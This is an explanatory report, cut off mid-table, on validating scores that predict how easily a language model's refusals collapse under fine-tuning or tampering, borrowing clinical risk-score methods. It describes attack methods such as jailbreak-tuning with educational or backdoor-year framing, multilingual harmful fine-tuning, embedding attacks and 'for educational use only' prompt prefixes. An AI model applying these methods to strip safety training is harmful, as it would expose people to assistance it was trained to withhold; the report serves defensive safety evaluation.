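# How to validate a pre-deployment alignment fragility score

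## What a fragility score predicts and how medicine tests a risk score

An alignment fragility score is a number that an assessor computes from a language model before release to predict how easily the model's safe behaviour will break later. Safe behaviour here mostly means refusing harmful requests, such as writing a phishing script. Developers train models to refuse, but a hostile user may find a prompt that gets round this training, or someone may undo it by training the model further on new data (fine-tuning). *Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this susceptibility alignment fragility. Fragility scores closely resemble the clinical risk scores used in medicine, where researchers have decades of practice in finding out when such scores fail on new patients.

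The usual safety test before release sends a model harmful requests and counts the refusals, so it measures the model's behavior only at that point. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on small sets of harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday tasks, and then sent each model 50 harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, five of the seven were safe, complying with at most a tenth of such requests. After training on 200 harmless examples, four of the five complied with all 50. The fifth, Google's Gemma-2-9B, complied with an average of 68% over three runs (range 48% to 80%), though it had complied with every request after training on some smaller sets. Companies do this kind of benign fine-tuning to make a chatbot better at their own tasks. All five models would have scored about the same on a refusal test beforehand.

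Deliberate attacks do at least as much damage. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Each model underwent nine kinds of tampering, including benign fine-tuning, with 40 settings tried for each kind. A grader scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model complied. For every model, at least one attack raised this score above 0.74 while lowering the model's result on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth.

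Since every one of the 21 models was vulnerable to some attack, a fragility score that predicted only whether some attack works could not tell them apart. The score has to concern a stated attack of a stated size. Even "fine-tuning on harmless data" is too loose a description. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reports that all the fine-tuning tested made models more harmful, but by amounts that depended strongly on the dataset, and that data with no apparent link to harmful content could still break safety. Statisticians call the outcome a score predicts the event. A usable event might be that a model complies with over half of a fixed set of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 200 named examples.

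At least three kinds of people would want such a forecast. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights cannot recall them afterwards or enforce safeguards on anyone who modifies them. A company choosing a model to fine-tune probably has several candidates that all pass a refusal test and wants the one whose refusals will survive fine-tuning. An auditor may have a long list of models and only enough money to test a few thoroughly. Hossain and colleagues' search takes about 360 attack runs per model (nine attacks with 40 settings each), whereas the score that Lee and colleagues propose requires only recording the model's internal activations on a thousand prompts.

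### Patients, hospitals and checkpoints

A clinical risk score uses measurements of a patient to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as death within 30 days of a heart attack. In this report's analogy, the patient corresponds to a checkpoint, the saved set of model weights that someone scores and releases. The outcome corresponds to a safety failure after a stated attack, and the hospital corresponds to a model family such as Llama or Qwen, whose models share a developer and a pretraining lineage.

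A risk score can come to depend on the doctors, equipment and local habits that patients in one hospital share, and nobody may notice until the score fails elsewhere. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024), the first in a three-part series in the medical journal *The BMJ*, gives the example of a covid-19 score built on 74,944 patients from nine regions of the UK. Its developers left out one region at a time, rebuilt the score on the other eight and tested it on the missing one. It ranked patients almost equally well in every region. If a fragility score did as well with whole model families left out, that would be good evidence that it works on new families.

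The analogy has several weaknesses, and the worst is the small number of models. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, report a rule of thumb that a score should be tested on at least 100 new patients who had the event and 100 who did not, which they regard as only a rough starting point. In a simulation, they took a covid-19 score whose probabilities were exactly right and tested it on samples of 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk under 5%, the estimated real risk ranged from 0 to about 30%, depending on the sample. Lee and colleagues ranked 16 models, of which six descend from Mistral, four each from Llama and Qwen, and one each from Gemma and Yi. Models from the same family are more like siblings than independent patients, so the effective sample size is somewhere between five and 16.

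Unlike diseases, attackers also choose their method. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on harmful examples wrapped in prompt tricks that get around refusals. Other attacks did more damage to the remaining seven. A score that predicts failure under one attack type (a class of attacks that work by one mechanism) may therefore be a poor predictor of failure under another, and attackers are free to use the types it predicts poorly.

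The remaining difference mostly helps the assessor, who can produce the outcome on demand. A doctor can't give a patient cancer to check a score, but an assessor can copy a checkpoint, attack the copy, observe the result, and repeat with a different attack. This avoids much of what slows medical validation, such as years of follow-up and patients who drop out. But it also gives the assessor an alternative to the score that doctors seldom have. Running the attack is better than predicting its result when the assessor can do so, so the score is only useful when there are too many models to attack or the attack takes too many resources.

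### Ten models

To define the terms, suppose an assessor has ten checkpoints and a score that gives each one a probability of the event. The assessor runs the stated attack on all ten, and four break while six hold.

| Checkpoint | After the attack | Predicted probability | The same, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | broke | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| B | broke | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| C | broke | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| D | broke | 0.90 | 0.45 |
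| E | held | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| F | held | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| G | held | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| H | held | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| I | held | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| J | held | 0.58 | 0.29 |

Discrimination is the ability to tell fragile models from robust ones. The standard measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen fragile model scores higher than a randomly chosen robust one. The best possible AUROC is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the fragile model scores higher in all of them, so the AUROC is 1. If E had broken and D had held, the robust model would score higher in one pair, and the AUROC would be 23/24, or 0.96.

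Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed outcomes. The score is poorly calibrated here. Its ten probabilities add up to 8, so the expected number of failures was eight, but there were four. Checkpoint J had a predicted risk of 58% and did not fail.

Halving every probability brings the expected number down to exactly four, and yet the result is still poor: A, which broke, now has a less than even chance of breaking. The average is right and the spread is too narrow. Statisticians measure spread with the calibration slope, the amount by which predictions need stretching or shrinking to fit new data. A slope below 1 means that the predictions were too extreme, and a slope above 1 that they were too timid. (With ten models that the score separates perfectly, the slope has no finite estimate at all, which gives some idea of how little ten models can reveal about calibration.)

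The AUROC is 1 in both columns because halving does not change the order. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a score for ovarian cancer. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 does not change the AUROC, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against the surgery she needs.

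A score is clinically useful if people make better decisions with it than without it. To assess this, the decision-maker first names a threshold probability, the predicted risk at which they would act. Suppose a developer holds back any checkpoint with a predicted risk of 50% or more. Using the original column, the developer holds back all ten checkpoints, which it could have done without a score. Using the halved column, it releases all ten, including the four that break. A threshold of 0.88 on the original column would have worked perfectly, but nobody could have known that before running the attack. Van Calster and colleagues insist that the threshold be based on the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm, not chosen to make the results look best. Net benefit expresses usefulness as a single figure by subtracting a weighted count of false alarms from the count of correct ones.

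If the assessor used the ten models to design or tune the score, they are the development cohort, and a perfect ranking may only mean that the score has been fitted to them. Internal validation estimates how the score would do on new models of the same sort. The assessor draws repeated samples from the development cohort, rebuilds the score on each, and measures how much worse each rebuilt score does on models that had less influence on it. External validation applies the finished score, unchanged, to models from outside the cohort, such as an unseen family or a later release. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) stress in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that refitting the score to the new data does not count as external validation.

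### Three claims and three tests

People claim that a risk score ranks cases by risk, gives the probability of the outcome in each case, or improves a decision. Each claim needs its own test, because evidence for one does not establish the others.

The ranking claim, which AUROC tests, is the most modest and may be all the auditor needs. In *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022) reviewed 70 papers of advice and found that discrimination, or how well a score ranks cases by risk, should come first when limited resources must go to the highest-risk cases. Poor discrimination is also the hardest problem to fix, because adjusting a score's probabilities can correct poor calibration but doesn't change the order of the cases.

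A company that wants to know whether its chosen model has a 5% or a 40% chance of losing its refusals needs a score that gives accurate probabilities, which a calibration plot can test. Many scores don't yet give probabilities. The Geometric Fragility Score of Lee and colleagues runs from 0.16 to 2.33 across their 16 models, so it can rank them, but someone would have to map it to probabilities before testing its calibration.

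Testing the decision claim requires comparing the score with what people would have done anyway. In part 2 of the series, Riley and colleagues tested a score for death after a heart attack on 38,642 patients. It ranked them well (AUROC 0.81), but its calibration slope was 0.72 and it overestimated high risks. It was still useful because the overestimates affected patients whom doctors would treat as high-risk in any case, and its probabilities were very good in the range where treatment decisions are made, roughly 5% to 10%. They also tested a score for the return of breast cancer, which had a calibration slope close to 1 but underestimated risk overall. At treatment thresholds below 38%, using that score was no better than treating everyone.

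Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a risk score can have strong discrimination or calibration after deployment and still make patients worse off. In what they call a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy, a score predicts poor outcomes for some group, doctors treat that group less, the patients do badly, and the score looks accurate. An auditor could make a similar mistake by attacking only the models with high scores. All the failures found would then be among high scorers, and the score would seem to work. The auditor can avoid this more easily than doctors can, by attacking some low-scoring models too.

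### The order of the tests

The *BMJ* series describes a sequence of steps that can be applied to checkpoints with little change. Part 1 covers the first two steps below, part 3 covers the sample size, and part 2 covers the rest.

1. Build the score on all the data available, and use resampling to estimate how far its results flatter it. Collins and colleagues advise against setting aside a random part of the data as a test set: with few cases, both parts end up too small.
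2. Leave out one cluster at a time (a hospital, or a model family), rebuild the score on the others and test it on the missing one.
3. Work out how many new cases an external test needs for a precise answer.
4. Obtain data that represent the setting where people will use the score. For a fragility score this means the kinds of checkpoint and attack that the user will face, which may not be the ones that are easiest to download.
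5. Apply the score exactly as its developers specified it.
6. Measure discrimination and calibration, with a smooth calibration curve over the whole range of predictions, and look at important subgroups separately.
7. If the score is to guide a decision, fix the thresholds in advance with the people who will decide, then compare the score with acting on every case and on none.
8. Report all of it, the unfavourable results included.

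Researchers then repeat steps 3 to 8 for each new setting, and again as time passes. Riley and colleagues write in part 2 that a model is "never completely validated", because patients and treatments change. Collins and colleagues object to the word "validated" itself, because a buyer learns from it only that somebody carried out a study, not how well the score did in it.

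## Published fragility scores and the evidence for them

The Geometric Fragility Score, which Lee and colleagues published in June 2026, comes closest to what a buyer or auditor would want. Three other measures have similar aims but less supporting evidence.

### How the Geometric Fragility Score works

A language model processes a prompt in a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents the text as lists of several thousand numbers, called activations. We can treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and describe directions in that space. The score depends on where the activations for harmful prompts lie relative to those for harmless prompts.

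1. The assessor takes two matched sets of prompts, harmful requests and harmless instructions. Both sets go through the aligned model, which developers have trained to refuse, and through its base model, the version from before that training. At every layer the assessor records the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins.
2. At each layer, a technique called contrastive principal component analysis (contrastive PCA) finds a direction along which the aligned model's activations vary a lot and the base model's vary little. Ordinary PCA looks for the greatest variation of any kind, which might only reflect topic. Discounting the base model's variation should leave mostly what the alignment training added.
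3. The assessor measures how far apart the two sets of prompts lie along this direction. The measure is Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. If d is 3 and both sets follow a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the averages puts only about 7% of each set on the wrong side.
4. The assessor compares this direction with the "refusal direction", which is the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. Earlier research found that deleting the refusal direction can stop a model from refusing. The overlap, c, is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions: 1 if they lie along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles.
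5. The assessor adds up the results over all L layers, giving later layers more weight:

GFS = Σ (ℓ/L) × |d| × (1 − c), for layers ℓ = 1 to L

For example, layer 24 of 32, with a separation of 3 and an overlap of 0.2, contributes 0.75 × 3 × 0.8 = 1.8 to the score. If the overlap were 0.6, it would contribute 0.9. So the score is high when a model strongly separates harmful from harmless prompts in its late layers, along directions other than the refusal direction.

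Lee and colleagues suggest that a small update may be less likely to erase refusal when the separation lies close to the refusal direction, but they offer this as an interpretation, not as proof. Their experiments give it mixed support. They deleted single directions from the activations of six models while the models answered 100 harmful prompts. Deleting the contrastive-PCA direction, which the score uses, clearly reduced refusals in only one model, Mistral-7B-v0.2 (from 31% to 9%). It made no real difference in Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Deleting other directions sometimes had a larger effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, deleting the leading direction from ordinary PCA cut refusals from 14% to 2%.

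Gemma-2-9B refused 96% of the prompts before any deletion and 92% after losing the refusal direction. Lee and colleagues set this aside because the model was already near the ceiling, though a model at 96% has plenty of room to fall. If Gemma's refusals really depended on that direction, one would expect deleting it to do more damage. (They deleted it at a single layer, so other layers may have made up for the loss.)

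### The formula and the printed scores

The formula above, as the paper prints it, probably did not produce the scores in the paper's main ranking. The depth weights add up to 16.5 over 32 layers, so a plain sum should usually be well above 2, but the ranking runs from 0.16 to 2.33. In a side check on eight models, the paper reports medians of about 7 for the formula as printed.

Dividing by the sum of the weights, which makes the score a weighted average, is consistent with every printed value. Dividing by the number of layers would limit the top model, Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B, to a score of at most 1.88, because it has 32 layers and a peak separation of 3.65, but its printed score is 2.33.

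The choice between a sum and a weighted average matters because a plain sum grows with the number of layers, and the models differ in depth. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, Qwen-2.5-3B has 36 and Qwen-2.5-7B has 28. If the printed scores are weighted averages, converting them to sums gives about 28 for Gemma, 27 for Qwen-2.5-3B and 24 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Gemma would then no longer have the lowest score among the models that matter most below, and the paper's main result would disappear. Anyone who reimplements the score from the formula could therefore get a different ranking from someone who runs the code that Lee and colleagues released.

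The choice of depth weights matters too, though less. On the same eight models, giving every layer equal weight produced a ranking that correlated at 0.69 with the original. Two schemes that still favoured late layers gave correlations of 0.86 and 0.88.

### Five models that started out safe

Lee and colleagues studied 21 models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters and ranked 16 of them. They left out the Qwen3 series because its activations depend on whether the user turns on its "thinking" mode. For the fine-tuning described earlier, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Two of the seven fine-tuned models already complied with 30% and 84% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, so only the other five can be used to test whether the score predicts the loss of safe behaviour. The table gives the percentage of 50 harmful requests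 that each of the five complied with, by number of training examples.

| Model | Family | Score | Before | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50, 100 and 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma | 1.315 | 2% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen | 1.468 | 4% | 2% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen | 1.670 | 0% | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Qwen | 1.899 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
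| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Llama | 2.285 | 4% | 80% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

Gemma has the lowest score and is the only model below full compliance after 200 examples, averaging 68% over three runs. If "robust" means anything short of full compliance, one model is robust and four are fragile. The score correctly ranks all four pairs of a robust and a fragile model, so its AUROC is 1.

A random ranking would give the only surviving model the lowest score one time in five. That calculation treats the five models as independent, but three of them are Qwens, and if those count as one, the chance is one in three. Testing more models would help a great deal if more than one survived. For example, if two of seven models had survived and received the two lowest scores, the chance would have been one in 21.

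The column for five examples gives some further support. Tulu-3, which had the highest score, complied with 80% of requests, while the other four models complied with at most 4%. A random ranking would put Tulu-3 at the top and Gemma at the bottom only one time in 20. This would be stronger evidence if someone had chosen those two columns in advance, because the experiment had seven training sizes and the other five don't show the same pattern. At 25 examples, Tulu-3 had the lowest compliance, although the gap was only two requests out of 50 and could easily be noise. At 50, 100 and 150 examples, every model complied with every request, so there were no differences for a score to predict.

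Gemma's result is odd because it complied fully at every size from 10 to 150 examples, then refused some requests again at 200. If the experiment had stopped at 150, no model would have counted as robust. Gemma also counts as broken if the event is defined, as suggested earlier, as complying with over half of the requests after 200 examples. It passed that threshold on average and in two of its three runs. The robust group would then be empty, so the AUROC could not be computed.

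The paper describes Tulu-3, Qwen-2.5-3B and Qwen-2.5-14B as held-out models, added after an original group of four. The original group already contained a Llama and a Qwen, so the additions introduced no new model family. All three added models complied fully after 200 examples. These results make it less likely that survival like Gemma's is common, but they don't show that low scores generally go with survival.

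Three models in the ranking have lower scores than Gemma but were not among the seven that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned. They are Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 (1.279), Yi-1.5-9B (0.962) and Mistral-Nemo-12B (0.160). If the score works and Mistral-Nemo starts out safe, its refusals should survive fine-tuning much better than Gemma's. Fine-tuning Mistral-Nemo to check this would be a small experiment and a far harder test of the score than any in the paper.

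There are also two simpler explanations for the ranking to rule out. The top four models were all aligned only with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and three of them descend from Mistral. The score may therefore reflect the training method, which a buyer can usually find in the model's documentation. Lee and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis that needs testing on more DPO models. The other possibility is that one term in the formula accounts for the whole ranking. Gemma's peak separation (3.38) is the second highest of the five, so separation alone would have made it look fragile. Its low score depends heavily on the overlap term, so it matters whether the formula included that term before anyone had fine-tuned Gemma.

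The paper's revised abstract makes more modest claims, which describe the evidence better. The 21 June version said that the results "establish GFS as a practical pre-deployment diagnostic" for flagging fragile refusal without an attack. The revised abstract says that they support activation-based diagnostics "as a complement to refusal tests" and specifies that Gemma's advantage appeared with the largest set of training examples. The paper leaves quantitative forecasting on separate models to future work.

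### The Alignment Quality Index

Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Refusals*, also measure how well a model separates safe from unsafe material internally. They run safe and unsafe pairs of prompts and completions through the model and combine the activations from all layers into one point per pair. The weights for this combination come from a training step that pushes safe and unsafe points apart, while the language model itself stays frozen. The Alignment Quality Index (AQI) then measures how cleanly the points fall into two clusters:

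AQI = λ × (1/XBI) + (1 − λ) × CHI, with λ = 0.5 by default

XBI, the Xie–Beni index, is the scatter within the clusters divided by the product of the number of points and the squared distance between the cluster centres. CHI, the Calinski–Harabasz index, is the scatter between the clusters divided by the scatter within them, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of points. Borah and colleagues combine the two because they expect XBI to capture local compactness and CHI to capture global separation.

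With only two clusters, though, the indices measure the same thing. Let W be the total scatter within the clusters, D the distance between their centres and n the number of points, half in each cluster. Then 1/XBI = nD²/W, and CHI = (n − 2)/4 × nD²/W. If n is the same for all models, CHI is a fixed multiple of 1/XBI, so the combined index ranks models by D²/W for any value of λ.

AQI treats strong separation between clusters as a sign of good alignment, whereas the Geometric Fragility Score treats it as a sign of fragility unless it lies along the refusal direction. The two measures use different inputs, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a model with very distinct clusters could get an excellent AQI and still be rated fragile by the Geometric Fragility Score. Finding out which is right would require fine-tuning many models and comparing the results with both scores.

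Borah and colleagues did not run that test. Their main comparison covers four cases, all based on Llama-2-Chat 7B, and two of them are the same model under ordinary and adversarial prompts. AQI fell from 0.85 to 0.40 across the four cases, and other language models' ratings of the outputs fell similarly. This shows that AQI agrees with present behaviour, which an assessor can measure directly.

The result closest to a fragility test comes from a single fine-tuning run. After training on ShareGPT, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, AQI dropped from 0.85 to 0.68, while the two output ratings hardly changed (0.83 to 0.82, and 0.80 to 0.79). Borah and colleagues interpret this as an early warning, but it could equally be a false alarm, since the reported experiment doesn't show whether refusals later failed. The experiment also compares a model before and after fine-tuning, whereas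 a fragility score has to be calculated before fine-tuning.

Borah and colleagues also tested adversarial prompts by adding phrases such as "for educational use only" to unsafe requests. The output ratings rose from about 0.3 to about 0.8, while AQI rose only from 0.34 to 0.42. This suggests that wording affects AQI less than it affects the output ratings, but it doesn't show which models a jailbreak would defeat. Borah and colleagues also warn that AQI values are not comparable across model families, which is a more basic problem for a company choosing between a Llama and a Qwen model.

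### Measures based on the weights

Attempts to score fragility go back at least to 2024. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the weights of four chat models and sent each noisy copy 80 harmful requests. Small amounts of noise left the refusals intact. Beyond a certain amount, the refusals disappeared almost at once, while the models' general abilities declined gradually. They use the term "safety basin" for the region of weights where refusals survive.

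Peng and colleagues' measure, VISAGE, is the average percentage of harmful requests that a model still refuses as the noise added to its weights varies from −0.5 to 0.5, where 0.5 means a change half as large as the weights of each layer. A model that refused every harmful request between −0.3 and 0.3 and none outside that range would score 60. They average the score over three random directions of noise because adding more barely changed the result.

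"Navigating the Safety Landscape" reports that models with higher VISAGE scores stay safer after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Llama-3-8B scored highest, followed by Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. These four models come from only two families, Llama and Mistral, because Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2. An ordinary refusal test would have ranked them in almost the same order. Out of 520 harmful requests, Llama-2 complied with one, Llama-3 with two, Mistral with six and Vicuna with 13. Only the two Llamas change places, and they differ by a single request. On these four models, VISAGE therefore adds little to what the refusal test already showed, and a random ranking of four models would be perfect one time in 24.

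Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) extended the idea of a basin in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*. They found that pre-training creates a large basin of basic capability and that fine-tuning creates smaller basins inside it for specific abilities such as maths, coding and safety. This would help explain how a model can stop refusing harmful requests but remain fluent and useful, since it would have left the safety basin without leaving the large one.

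But random noise may be a poor substitute for fine-tuning. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (February 2026) proves that a random step in a space with billions of dimensions hardly moves the model along any small set of sensitive directions. If 1,000 directions matter in a model with 3 billion weights, the expected share of the squared step length that falls in them is one part in three million. Yet harmless fine-tuning often breaks refusals, so its steps can't be random in this sense.

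The paper's explanation is the Alignment Instability Condition, which has three parts:

- Safe behaviour is sensitive to changes in only a few directions in the space of weights. The paper identifies these with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the model's output probabilities change as the weights move.
- The first fine-tuning steps almost entirely avoid those directions.
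- The curvature of the fine-tuning objective bends the path towards them. The paper calls the strength of this effect γ.

Suppose g is the gradient of the fine-tuning objective at the start, and ∇g is the matrix describing how the gradient changes as the weights move. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by about −tg + (t²/2)(∇g)g. The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, but the second does, so movement in those directions grows in proportion to t². The damage to safe behaviour grows with the square of that movement, and therefore with t⁴, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. This applies only early in training, and the simplest version of the proof assumes that the model starts out perfect at the safe behaviour.

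The theory would explain why refusals seem to collapse suddenly, and γ would be a natural fragility score for a planned fine-tuning run. But nobody has computed γ for a real language model because, according to the paper, the calculation takes too much computation. The experiments use a simpler Overlap Score, which measures how far a model's weights moved in the sensitive directions. The paper presents this score as a way to assess risk before deployment. However, the weight changes are known only after the model has been fine-tuned, and at that point developers could test it directly with harmful requests.

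The experiments covered two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, and seven fine-tuning datasets. When fine-tuning updated all the weights, the Overlap Score was high for openly harmful data and for sets of bad medical and financial advice, and low for ordinary tasks. The exception was a set of 100 examples picked from Alpaca because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. It raised harmfulness to about 3.7 on a 1-to-5 scale in both models, but its Overlap Score was similar to those of the ordinary tasks. Under LoRA, which Lee and colleagues used in all their fine-tuning tests, overlap had no clear relationship with harm.

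In two LoRA runs on Llama, with ordinary summarising and maths data, harmfulness went from 1.11 to 1.10, so the paper's statement that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful is also incorrect. The experiments compare datasets within each model, which may help someone decide what to train on. More importantly for a buyer, they don't test whether the measure can distinguish a fragile checkpoint from a robust one.

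All four measures have been tested far less than the attacks have. Hossain and colleagues alone tampered with 21 models in nine ways. The last three columns of the table cover the further tests that a score would need in medicine.

| Measure | Models and families tested | Attack types | Ranking | New families | Calibration | Better decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric Fragility Score | 5 initially safe models, 3 families | Benign fine-tuning | Lone survivor had the lowest score (one in five by chance) | No | No | No |
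| Alignment Quality Index | Variants of 1 model, 1 family | Benign fine-tuning (one run), adversarial prompts | Not tested | No | No | No |
| VISAGE | 4 models, 2 families | Harmful fine-tuning | Reported to match, but close to a plain refusal test | No | No | No |
| Alignment Instability Condition (Overlap Score) | 2 models, 2 families | Benign and harmful fine-tuning | Not tested; compares datasets | No | No | No |

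## Defining the outcome the score must predict

In 2026, two teams published results from fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. Lee and colleagues found that the model then complied with every harmful request they tested. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that it complied with 4.5%, down from 7.3% before fine-tuning. The teams used different adapter sizes, harmful requests and judges (the programs that decide whether a reply is harmful), and other training settings may also have differed. A score that rated this model as fragile would therefore be correct only if it were checked against Lee and colleagues' results.

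Nobody can validate the bare claim that a model is fragile, because no result could count against it. If the model withstands an attack, the score's defenders can say the attack was too weak. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue that a benchmark score at best measures performance on one dataset and one stated problem, and that any wider conclusion needs extra assumptions. They advise researchers to write down the intended conclusion first, then the conditions under which it would follow.

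### The prediction in one sentence

A testable prediction has six parts: the checkpoints, the attack, the amount of it, the prompts, the judge and the cut-off. With all six filled in, it might read:

The score gives the probability that a chat model will comply with more than 20% of 330 listed harmful requests after LoRA fine-tuning (rank 32, learning rate 0.0002) for five passes over 5,000 listed Alpaca examples. It applies to models of 3 to 32 billion parameters that comply with at most 10% of these requests at release. A named version of a judge model classifies each response as compliant or not, using a fixed rubric.

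The condition about behaviour at release excludes models that have little safety to lose. The amount of training has to include the number of passes, because 100 examples in batches of 20 give 25 weight updates over five passes but only five over one pass. The assessor should also fix the number of repeat runs and average their results, because Gemma-2-9B's compliance varied so much between runs.

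The outcome definition should match what the score's user will do. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples were enough to bring compliance with harmful requests back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. A company that always adds such safety examples needs a prediction about models that have been trained on them.

### TamperBench as a reference standard

In medicine, a reference standard is the best available way to find out who has a disease, such as a biopsy, and researchers compare quicker tests with it. The closest equivalent for fragility is TamperBench, a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues. It includes 21 models: eight from the Qwen3 series, six from Llama 3, two from Mistral, and five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers hardened against tampering.

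Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model, six on 1,350 harmful examples and two on 1,350 harmless passages from BookCorpus, a collection of books. For each of these attacks, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, the chat format and the number of training steps (from 16 to 1,024), and used earlier results to choose later combinations. The ninth, the embedding attack, optimises 20 artificial tokens in the model's input instead of changing its weights. It takes seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning run, so the team used one fixed configuration from earlier research. Each model therefore undergoes 320 fine-tuning runs and one embedding attack, fewer than the 360 runs given earlier.

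The team then discarded every run in which the model lost more than a tenth of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and kept the most harmful of the rest. Without this limit, the search can select a run that severely damages the model's general abilities. The most harmful full fine-tuning run, for example, lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 59% to 18%. Chance still decides some borderline cases because the team used only 560 of the test's questions. A model that originally scores 45% may lose up to 4.5 points, and the standard error of its score is about 2 points.

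The harm measure is StrongREJECT. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether each reply is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, and any other reply gets the average of the two ratings, rescaled from 0 to 1. The table gives the mean over the 21 models for the six attacks that train on harmful data.

| Attack | Training data | Mean harmfulness |
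|---|---|---|
| Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning | Harmful examples framed as educational | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | Harmful examples, all weights updated | 0.82 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Harmful examples, small add-on trained | 0.81 |
| Backdoor jailbreak-tuning | Harmful examples with a fixed phrase about the current year | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | Harmful examples in French | 0.76 |
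| Style-modulation jailbreak-tuning | Harmful examples with a bland "neutral context" framing | 0.76 |

The embedding attack did comparatively little damage to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Training on harmless books also did less damage, leaving Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an average harmfulness of 0.35, compared with 0.85 for the malicious attacks.

In the Qwen3 series, models with post-training (the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) generally ended up less harmful than their base versions. At 4 billion parameters, for example, the post-trained model averaged 0.76 over the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the base model. In Llama 3, by contrast, the post-trained models ended up more harmful, clearly at 1 billion parameters and very slightly at 3 and 8 billion.

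Part of the explanation is that StrongREJECT measures the quality of a harmful answer as well as the willingness to give one. After the attacks, both versions of Llama-3-8B refused 10% of requests, but the post-trained version gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. Model size has a similar effect. The smallest Qwen3 base model scored 0.76 and the largest 0.84, although they refused about equally often (12% and 10%). A fragility score that only tracked model size would therefore seem to predict some of this apparent difference in robustness. If the score is meant to predict the loss of refusals, refusals should define the outcome, and answer quality should be reported separately.

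TamperBench also includes models that a validation study of fragility should leave out. Eight of its 21 models are base models, and Mistral-7B-Instruct already had a harmfulness of 0.64 before any tampering, so at most 12 can have started out safe.

Defining the event as "some attack succeeds" does not separate these models. All 21 had a worst case above 0.74, so a cut-off of 0.7 counts every model as broken and leaves AUROC no pairs of broken and unbroken models to compare. Adding larger models probably wouldn't help, because Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 in smaller searches. Raising the cut-off wouldn't help either, because the worst cases of the undefended 7B and 8B models all lie between 0.86 and 0.90, and a cut-off in that range would sort them mostly by noise.

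### Outcomes that differ between models

One way to get both events and non-events is to give the attacker a small fixed budget. Hossain and colleagues tried a weakened LoRA attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. It brought Qwen3-8B and the base version of Llama-3-8B to 0.56 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 0.39. With a defence called Booster, the first two reached only 0.07 and 0.41, and a variant of another defence, TAR, held Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 0.22. A cut-off of 0.5 would give two events and four non-events. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, every defended version scored at least 0.82. (The team had tuned these defences against the weakened attack, so other small attacks may do more damage.)

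The assessor has to fix the fine-tuning budget before seeing any results. Guo and colleagues aligned a Llama 3.1 model using DPO, then fine-tuned it on harmless Alpaca examples. The model complied with none of the harmful requests before fine-tuning, 66.96% after 100 examples and 67.88% after 5,000. Going from 100 to 5,000 examples made it comply with only about three more of the 330 requests. For this model, almost all of the collapse happened below 100 examples, and a study that began at 100 would miss it.

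The amount may still make a difference above 100. The main experiment compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on six checkpoints: two released models, and versions of each with extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each checkpoint complied with after harmless fine-tuning.

| Checkpoint | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
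|---|---|---|---|---|
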